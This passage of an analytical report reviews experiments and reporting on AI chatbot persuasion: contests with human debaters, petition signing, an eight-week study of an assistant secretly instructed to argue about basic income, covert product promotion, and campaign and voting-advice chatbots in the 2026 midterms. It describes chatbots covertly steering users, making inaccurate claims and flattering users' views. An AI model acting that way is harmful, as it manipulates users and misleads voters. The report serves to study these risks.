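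Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at the 500 conversations that a statistical model had predicted would be the most persuasive, given the chatbot, its instructions and its training. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, the shift was 26.1 points. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average conversation. That is roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones per conversation, instead of about 5 and 1.

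The exact percentages are uncertain. With the same instruction, 56% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate in one experiment and 72% in the next, a difference as large as those the researchers attribute to the instruction. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable, and in both experiments the instruction to use information made GPT-4.5 less accurate.

The errors do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one large open model to make up information, it was slightly less persuasive than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, though the difference could be due to chance. But this was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the conditions in the study gives better evidence. Among chatbots that made the same number of claims, those that made more false ones were not reliably more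 persuasive. A likely explanation for the errors is that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of those it can produce reliably and fills the gap with less reliable claims.

If so, developers could reduce the errors without making the models much less persuasive. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations made them nearly five percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive. In the models and methods tested, accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose, but other training might avoid this trade-off.

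### A contest with debaters and canvassers

If conversations persuade by supplying many claims quickly, AI should have an advantage over people, who need time to think and type. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the AI models followed the instruction to use information. The control group in these experiments chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

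The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best performers among the tournament winners, canvassers and debaters won up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the ten policies that everyone argued about. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
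|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two 4-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

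The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, which they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. The coaching tool let them talk to that AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterward they wrote longer messages with more claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could be chance. No individual debater's estimated effect, before or after coaching, was as large as the AI's average.

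The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. So the researchers also tested an AI that had to write at roughly human length and speed. Models don't reliably obey a word limit, so the researchers set a new target each day:

next target = (human average − p × average so far) ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of planned conversations already finished. If the human average is 54 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is (54 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 50 words. The AI also waited an average of 92 seconds before each reply.

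With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The conversations had about as many turns as before, so the AI did not lose its lead because people got bored and left early.

This is strong evidence that length and speed together gave the AI its advantage. The researchers think the reason is the number of claims, which the limits cut from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings give this some support. Under the limits, ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

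But the debaters' own figures don't fully fit this explanation. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive than they were. The debaters may have chosen better claims or used them better. The limits also gave people more time to think about each reply, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of fewer claims from the effect of more time to consider them.

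The contest also suited AI in some ways. Canvassers and debaters mostly persuade by speaking, but here they had to type. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing while they waited for an answer. The results show that AI is better than these experts at persuading strangers by text, but they don't show what would happen on a doorstep or between people who already trust each other.

### From opinions to actions

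A change of attitude matters more if it affects what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which chatbots asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and child poverty. A signature counted only if participants entered their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

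The chatbots that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few to compare, the true correlation could, by a standard calculation, be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The study therefore found no evidence of a link, but it does not rule one out.

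The comparison of instructions is more convincing because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. In the second experiment, providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

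Attitudes also changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. The chatbot therefore prompted many of the people who signed to act on a view they already held, as campaigns do when they remind supporters to vote. This can be useful, but it involves little deliberation.

The contest with human experts included a similar test. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with 7p for the canvassers. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

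### Learning facts or giving way to them

A chatbot that presents many facts may change people's minds because they learn things that bear on the policy and adjust their views, which would be encouraging. But people might also give in because they face more claims than they can check. Either explanation would account for why information persuades, and why the AI lost its advantage when it had to slow down.

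Some evidence suggests that AI persuades people by helping them learn. People responded more to facts than to appeals designed around their values or feelings. In both the *Science* study and the petition study, attitudes changed most where people said they had learned most. Some of the change also lasted. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the expert contest after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points but was still distinguishable from zero, which would be surprising if people had only been agreeing out of politeness. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points and was no longer detectable. Views that people adopt without much thought should fade quickly, and the AI's effect faded no faster than the humans'.

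However, these studies asked people how much they had learned and did not test them on the facts. In the expert contest, inaccurate claims were linked just as strongly as accurate ones to people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly to persuasion. Participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

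It is hard to see how participants could have done better. In a conversation of the median length, 14 minutes, 37 claims would leave 23 seconds for each, with no time for typing replies. The coached debaters' four or five would leave about three minutes for each.

A more recent experiment varied only what people knew about the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave a newer OpenAI model the same instruction to use information and had it talk to 1,500 British adults about issues on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points. A label saying that the content was AI-generated made no difference, since almost everyone already knew. Among people who had read the chatbot's instructions beforehand, support rose by only 6.3 points. About 16% of this group also openly disagreed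 with the chatbot at some point, compared with 7% of those who saw no disclosure.

If people had already been allowing for a one-sided source, the disclosure should have changed little. The result suggests that many of them had taken an advocate's selection of facts for a fair summary. It may exaggerate the problem, because the instructions they were shown included an order for the AI to hide its goal of persuading them, which would make most people suspicious. Even then, about half the effect remained, so people who knew they were hearing one side were still partly persuaded.

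Some people may also be easier to persuade than others. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI advisers argued for either the right or the wrong answer to a question. Of the dispositions that make people open to persuasion, not enjoying effortful thinking was the most clearly linked to being persuaded.

Researchers could separate the two accounts by giving everyone the same claims at different speeds, or the same number of claims with different proportions of false ones. They would then test what people knew and whether their new opinions survived the best opposing arguments. Without such an experiment, the most plausible reading combines the two accounts, with people treating the claims as evidence but rarely being able to tell which ones are true. If so, their new opinions are only as sound as the chatbot's claims, which vary widely in accuracy.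 In the expert contest, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

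## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use

In most of the studies described so far, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen political subject with a chatbot. A company could instead slip political arguments into the conversations people already have with its chatbot about things like recipes and homework. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did this clumsily in May 2025, when it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in chats about baseball, but a subtler attempt might go unnoticed.

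Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argued that AI's ability to persuade may be hard to turn into influence outside a study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. But covert persuasion is designed to go unnoticed, so a lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested covert persuasion directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, released a week after Tadepalli's article.

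### A purpose-built assistant

The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and file uploads. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. New users could bring a summary of their preferences from their previous chatbot. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning trips, to get them used to the assistant before the main experiment. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

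In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks. The covert group (1,422 people) had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. The control group (1,106) and the overt group (632) had the ordinary assistant. In the final survey, the overt group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view of UBI, while the other two groups chatted about autumn.

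Under the hidden instruction, the assistant was to make its case only when a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and then in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. A bookkeeper who asked whether software would replace her might get a normal answer, followed by a remark that a basic income would cushion the loss. A second AI model checked whether each remark fitted the conversation, and the platform deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

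Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because they expected it to be an easy case. Many Americans have no firm opinion on it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and it relates to everyday worries about money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

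### How rarely the subject came up

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see the assistant mention UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on its home page. All three groups got these features, so the comparison remained fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the assistant mention UBI. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

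Even with this help, UBI came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and not all of those included an argument about it. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side. The assistant often acknowledged UBI's benefits first when it was assigned to oppose the policy, and often left out the drawbacks when it was assigned to support it.

The assistant would have fewer chances to persuade people on most political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The researchers also paid people $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, so the assistant would probably have had fewer chances in ordinary use.

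### The covert and overt effects

| | Covert, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI, three questions | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, yes or no | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| "Trying to persuade me" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| "Felt biased" | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

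The first three rows measure movement towards the side the chatbot argued. One overt conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert remarks. The covert effect of 0.05 scale points is about the average effect of a single campaign advertisement in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments.

The effect is also barely distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant on the test the researchers registered in advance, which looked only for movement in the intended direction (p = 0.025), but the usual 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.069. In seven weekly surveys, which used only one of the three questions, the covert group never differed detectably from the others. The one-point change in yes-or-no support could easily be due to chance.

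### The effect on people who heard the argument

An obvious explanation for the small effect is that so few people received the message. To test this, Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those who did. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of having a conversation that argued the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing by that share, as in the example of the high-street chat that half the residents never opened, gives the effect per person exposed:

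0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The researchers' unrounded figure is 0.068, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. It depends on the assumption that the hidden instruction affected only people who had at least one such conversation. If vaguer mentions of UBI also changed some minds, the true effect of hearing the argument was smaller than 0.068.

Exposing everyone would have doubled the covert effect, but the overt conversation would still have had about five times the effect. Rare exposure therefore explains a factor of two in the tenfold difference, and something else must explain the remaining factor of about five.

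The models could persuade people. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, a single conversation about UBI moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, the more advanced option.

A likelier reason is that a passing remark is a weak form of argument. In a typical covert conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People who saw the assigned side at all saw it in about 2.7 conversations on average, so they may have read roughly 150 words in total. That is not far short of 212, but the words were scattered over several weeks and attached to answers about something else. Someone asking how to fill in a tax form has little reason to think about a sentence on basic income.

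The timing of the survey also favoured the overt conversation. People rated UBI immediately after it, whereas the covert group might have read their last argument weeks earlier. Among the quarter of people who had given the assistant an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.10 SD, or about 0.14 SD per person exposed. People were in this subgroup because of what they chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive. Fading probably does not explain the whole difference between the overt and covert effects, though. If the overt effect had faded as much in five weeks as the effect of Chen and colleagues' chatbot did, about 0.2 SD would have remained, three times the overall covert effect.

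The researchers had planned a follow-up survey four weeks later, which would have shown how long both effects lasted. They cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

More exposure did not lead to more persuasion either. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion they would give the assistant. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their views moved no further. This is a weak test, because an experiment of this size could easily miss even double a very small effect.

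### Hidden arguments on a subject already under discussion

An earlier test on the same platform, in July 2026, had a less comforting result. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. For a randomly chosen half of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to mention harms unless asked. It gave the other users a balanced account.

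Users who got the one-sided version became 0.17 SD more favourable to social media. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, about 60% of its original size. By nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The change came mainly from two questions about harm. Users became less likely to agree that heavy use harms young people's mental health or that scientists consider social media harmful.

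The researchers had not registered this test in advance. The comparison group heard both sides, so the 0.17 SD is the difference between a one-sided and a two-sided conversation. A comparison with no conversation might have given a different figure. But the difference still matters for public deliberation, because it measures how far people's views shift when an assistant leaves out one side.

Velez and colleagues liken this test to their overt one because both had people discuss a set subject. But the assistant still hid its purpose, as it did with UBI, so secrecy alone doesn't make an argument ineffective. The UBI assistant's main handicap was having to work its subject into conversations about other things.

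Shopping experiments support this reading. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an ebook from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. The share was 61.2% with a chatbot told to promote them, and 40.7% with a chatbot told to do so without being noticed. Concealment made the promotion less effective, but the share was still nearly double the search engine's, and only 14.6% of shoppers using the concealed version noticed any bias.

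These shoppers had asked for a recommendation, so the chatbot never needed to change the subject. They probably also cared less about which novel they chose than voters care about a policy.

Autocomplete has a similar advantage. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The assisted writers' opinions moved towards that side, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. The shift is about ten times the covert UBI effect, but the researchers had chosen the issue and everyone was already writing about it.

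A company that wanted to influence opinion covertly would therefore do better to slant its answers to political questions than to bring up politics unprompted. Its main obstacle would be that people seldom ask such questions. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the UBI platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections.

### What users noticed

The covert group trusted the assistant no less than the control group did, but rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it, by 0.11 SD each. All four differences were between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so most users can't have been sure that anything was wrong.

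Hiding the argument seems to have done little to reduce perceived bias relative to the amount of persuasion achieved. The overt chatbot's effect on perceived bias was about 3.6 times its effect on opinion (1.28 ÷ 0.36), and the covert assistant's was about 3.5 times (0.12 ÷ 0.034). These ratios are rough because the covert effects are uncertain and the two groups rated different chatbots.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying this could drive away some customers. They may be right, but the experiment recorded only what people said they would do. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others, which isn't surprising because the researchers were paying for ten conversations a week. The four differences were only just statistically significant after correction for the number of questions, and the researchers added those questions to their plan late in the experiment.

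Participants had also learned from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material, so they may have been more watchful than ordinary users. Someone who has used the same chatbot for years and stored their work in it might put up with more bias before leaving.

### Limits in both directions

Several of the experiment's design choices should have made covert persuasion easier than usual. The researchers picked a subject on which few people had firm views, paid people to keep talking, and added features to create more opportunities for persuasion. The effect would probably be smaller if the subject were abortion or a presidential candidate whom voters have heard about for years.

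The assistant may also have been less persuasive than one built by a determined company for other reasons. The researchers deliberately kept its instruction restrained, did not feed it biased sources, and gave it no extra training in persuasion. Such training made small open models much more persuasive in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Four weeks is also a short time to build trust in an assistant. Users who already trusted it at the start moved somewhat more than those who didn't (0.060 compared with 0.021 SD), although that difference could be due to chance.

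A company could remove some of these restraints, but users and outside auditors could more easily catch an assistant that argued harder or more often. The company also could not easily make people want to talk about politics. The experiment is therefore good evidence that slipping brief remarks into unrelated conversations is an inefficient way to change opinion, but weaker evidence about a chatbot that gives slanted answers to political questions.

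The volunteers were also unrepresentative of voters in the three states. About half were registered Democrats and 16% were registered Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all registered voters there.

### A small effect on many people

The effect of one percentage point may not carry over to a company's chatbot with tens of millions of users. The assistant in this experiment argued against whatever each person believed, whereas a company would presumably push everyone the same way, with much of its effort going to people who already agreed.

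Suppose a third of the voters in a referendum on basic income use the same assistant, which argues for the policy for eight weeks. In the experiment, about 40% of users were opposed or neutral at the start. If the assistant wins over one in 100 of those people, the share of all voters who change sides is:

1/3 × 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.13%

In a referendum with 10 million votes, that is about 13,000 people. Each moves from no to yes, so the margin changes by about 26,000 votes, which would decide only a very close contest. At the upper end of the confidence interval (3.7 points), the share would be about 0.5%, which would decide more contests. At the lower end, the attempt would shift votes toward no.

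Opponents of a campaign can see its advertisements and reply to them, but they can't reply to a sentence in someone's private conversation with a chatbot about a tax return. Even a small effect from covert persuasion may therefore go unopposed, an advantage this sum leaves out. Covert persuasion also fails the test of freedom from manipulation, whatever the size of its effect.

### News selection and steering over years

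A chatbot could also influence opinion by choosing which news people see, without arguing for anything. The UBI experiment did not test this, because every group received the same economics story in the assistant's daily news digest.

The closest evidence comes from social media. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to use either a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one became more conservative on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and showed fewer posts from traditional news organisations. It had no detectable effect on party identification.

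That is about three and a half times the covert UBI effect, over a similar period. It shows that selecting which posts people see can change their opinions without a conversation. The effect came from a whole feed of posts on many subjects, though, so a chatbot's news summary might not do the same.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, one of the researchers points out that people have used such feeds for years, while studies rarely last more than a few weeks.

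Chatbot studies are usually even shorter. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Several of the changes they found in how people dealt with the chatbot came mainly from repeated use, whether or not it remembered anything about them. This is some reason to expect longer use to matter, but the study was about advice, not politics.

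Whether years of covert arguments would add up depends on how fast each week's effect fades. Suppose an assistant adds the same small amount every week, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. The effect then levels off at:

long-run effect = effect after eight weeks ÷ (1 − r⁸)

If a fifth of the effect fades each week (r = 0.8), the 0.034 SD effect in the UBI experiment would never exceed about 0.04 SD, however long the covert remarks continued. If only 2% fades each week (r = 0.98), it would eventually reach about 0.23 SD. The weekly surveys were too imprecise to distinguish between these cases. In the social media test, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 SD in three weeks, which implies that about 84% of it remained from one week to the next. At that rate, years of covert remarks would have little more effect than eight weeks did.

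This estimate could be too low if a chatbot changed people's habits as well as their opinions. Someone who starts getting news from a source the chatbot recommended will keep seeing that source's arguments, as X users did after following new accounts. The effect would then no longer depend on remembering what the chatbot said.

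## Campaign chatbots and AI voting advice in the 2026 US midterms

The covert assistant in the basic income experiment had few chances to persuade because its users seldom talked about politics. Before the November 2026 congressional elections, however, some campaigns texted voters and had a chatbot answer anyone who replied. Other voters asked general-purpose chatbots about the candidates.

### How campaigns text with AI

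An AI caller named Ashley had already made thousands of phone calls in 2023 for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* (2023). But Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* argued in November 2025 that no American campaign had yet held two-way conversations with voters on a massive scale.

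In the newer systems, a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when somebody replies, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Convos, one of the companies selling the service, advises campaigns to send one sentence, an introduction and a question. Its co-founder Tom Carroll says the chatbot then answers within 30 seconds, in any language. The company told Campaigns & Elections, in *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, that this replaces the usual "big block of information followed by a link".

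The vendor gives a language model campaign-approved material and instructions on how to engage voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Convos uses the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, and voters can text the number again at any time during the campaign (KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*). The system also records what each voter cares about. If a voter asks about the cost of child care, the chatbot gives her the candidate's position, and the campaign can mention child care in later messages to her.

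Voters can choose the subject when they talk to a campaign chatbot, which they can't do with an advertisement. Chatbots also give people who would never meet the candidate a way to be heard. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia who describes himself as "pretty against AI", told CBS News that he used the chatbots to make voters feel listened to. However, a chatbot limited to material the campaign has approved is unlikely to mention the best reasons to vote for someone else. It may also make mistakes when speaking for the candidate. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a firm that organises for progressive causes, told NPR that people can get chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things".

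### How many people reply

The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026, in which candidates ran without party labels. To support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The message introduced its sender as "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions." The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, or about 0.9%, responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Taylor won easily, but the result can't show whether the chatbot helped.

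Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. It also said that 5–10% of people respond. These figures could both be right if the firm texted between 200,000 and 600,000 people roughly 4 to 12 times each. Alternatively, it may count a one-word reply as a response but not as a conversation. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, gives a response rate of 1.7% for one campaign.

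All these numbers come from campaigns or from companies with a commercial interest, and replying isn't the same as having a discussion. Vector Political says that 10–20% of the people who respond exchange ten or more texts. That is about as long as the conversations in the persuasion experiments, which typically ran for three to seven rounds of messages. By the firm's own figures, it had perhaps 2,000 to 6,000 such conversations.

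### Votes gained per million people texted

The formula from the start of the report (share reached × effect per person × persistence) can be used to estimate votes from these rates. The share who reply is roughly known, but the effect per person and its persistence must be assumed because the vendors have published no measurements of them.

Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1% reply. Assume that the conversation raises the share of them voting for the candidate by 3 percentage points. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a single chatbot's effect on stated vote was a little over 1 point in the United States and 4 to 5 points in Canada. Assume also that half the effect lasts until the election:

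1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 150 votes

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they are.

| Input | Range | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reply | 0.9% to 10% | 135 to 1,500 |
| Share of repliers who talk long enough to be affected | 10% to 100% | 15 to 150 |
| Effect on each of them | 1 to 5 percentage points | 50 to 250 |
| Persistence | 0.25 to 1 | 75 to 300 |

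The first two rows together determine how many people the chatbot actually reaches, and they matter most. The gain varies more than a hundredfold between the worst and best cases for reach, compared with fivefold for the effect and fourfold for persistence. A first message that more people answered would therefore help a campaign more than a more persuasive model. If only 1% reply, a chatbot that won over all of them would gain at most 10,000 votes per million people texted.

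Fading may also be the easiest problem to solve, since a campaign can send its texts in the last few days, as Defend Our Courts did. If the effect had been 5 points and hadn't faded, 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin would have gained Taylor about 500 votes. That could matter in a very close race, but this one was lopsided.

The other 99% of recipients may have read the first message without answering it. If that text changed the vote of one recipient in 5,000, the campaign would gain 200 votes per million recipients, more than the 150 from the conversations. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for conventional contact close to a general election was a higher rate, one in 800. The unanswered texts could also lose the campaign votes. A woman in Cleveland who gets up to five political messages a day told NPR that they make her "super, super annoyed".

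Vendors also sell the service as a way to listen. A candidate who learned what worried thousands of constituents, and changed a policy as a result, would be helping public deliberation. But the one person in 100 who answers a campaign text is unlikely to be typical of the rest. A campaign can also use the replies to present a policy more persuasively without changing it.

### How often voters ask a chatbot

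About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Most of those searches are unrelated to politics. The most detailed figures cover Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published a month after the vote, added figures for Election Day.

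| Share of US conversations on Claude's consumer app | One week, reported in mid-October | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Touching on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | about 10% |
| Specifically about elections or voting | 0.51% | more than 5% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | not reported |

In October, requests for a recommendation made up about one in 50 of the conversations about elections, but that figure is based on only about 25 cases (0.01% of 250,000). The share of all conversations that were about elections was about ten times higher on Election Day, but Anthropic doesn't say how much requests for a recommendation rose.

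It does report that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. Conventional campaigning also persuades more people on ballot measures. Someone who asks for advice has agreed to listen, which campaigns struggle to get people to do with a text message. So the advice could affect the vote in a small contest even if few people ask for it.

Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent analysis of data that Anthropic released for April and May, also found that most people want information. Politics was the main topic of about 0.5% of American conversations, and only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. The 0.5% figure is much lower than Anthropic's 5.75% because it excludes conversations that merely touch on politics.

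Eight states in the data held primary elections in May. The analysis compared them with 22 states that voted later and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. Conversations about news and personal finance didn't rise in the same way, which suggests that the elections caused the increase.

Surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found that only about 3–4% of American adults had used Claude in the previous week. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that people send chatbots 650,000 political prompts a week, mostly to ChatGPT and Google's AI. The AI-marketing platform Evertune produced the estimate for a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats.

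The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so 4% is about 10.6 million people. If each had five conversations with Claude in a week, and 5.75% of those were political, there would be about 3 million political conversations a week on Claude alone. The estimate of 650,000 is therefore probably too low, or covers a much narrower range of questions. On the same assumption, about 5,000 people a week in October were asking Claude whom or what to vote for.

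### Wrong answers and tailored recommendations

Fortune (2024) reported that election officials and researchers tested five language models in January 2024 and found that the models invented polling places. AI companies have since connected their chatbots to better sources. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now gets voting locations and deadlines from Democracy Works, a non-profit that checks them with election officials, and live results from the Associated Press. Claude shows a banner directing people to a Democracy Works site.

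These measures help only if the chatbot uses the right source. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the midterms. For the rest, they relied on what they had learned in training, which can't include a candidate who entered the race afterwards. The tests measured whether the models searched, but a model can search and still give a wrong answer. The day before the election, McQue reported that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

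Evertune, by contrast, found that chatbots wouldn't endorse anyone. The way a voter asks may explain the difference. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help voting strategically to stop a Republican, Spencer Pratt, from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member.

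The advice fit her goal, but it may not have been good strategy. Only the top two candidates advanced to the general election, so keeping Pratt out of it required both Bass and Raman to beat him. A vote for whichever of them was closer to finishing third would have helped most. Bass and Raman both advanced. A voter who follows a recommendation without checking the reasoning can't tell whether it serves her aim.

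Any voting guide is meant to fit its advice to the user's values. A chatbot's advice becomes flattery when it leaves out facts the person would not welcome, such as a weakness in the candidate they already prefer. This woman asked for progressive sources, so Claude was following her instructions when it supplied them. A conservative who made the equivalent request would presumably get conservative sources, and each would be better informed about one side.

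Anthropic's published test of political bias could miss flattery. It checks whether Claude engages equally well with prompts from across the political spectrum, and the two models scored 95% and 96%. A chatbot could score well by writing a long, careful defence of whatever each user already believed. To test for flattery, researchers could put the same question to the chatbot from users who had stated opposite views, and count how many facts unfavourable to each user's side it mentioned.

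### How campaigns try to shape the answers

Campaigns have noticed that voters ask chatbots about them. In the Georgia Senate race, Evertune found that chatbots repeatedly cited the website of the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, because its pages on his positions were detailed and clearly labelled. On the economy, chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republican case, which linked energy production to lower government costs, and didn't combine the Democrats' scattered points into a single argument. Evertune advised campaigns to write pages that begin with a problem, as voters' questions do, and noted that chatbots often cite old YouTube interviews.

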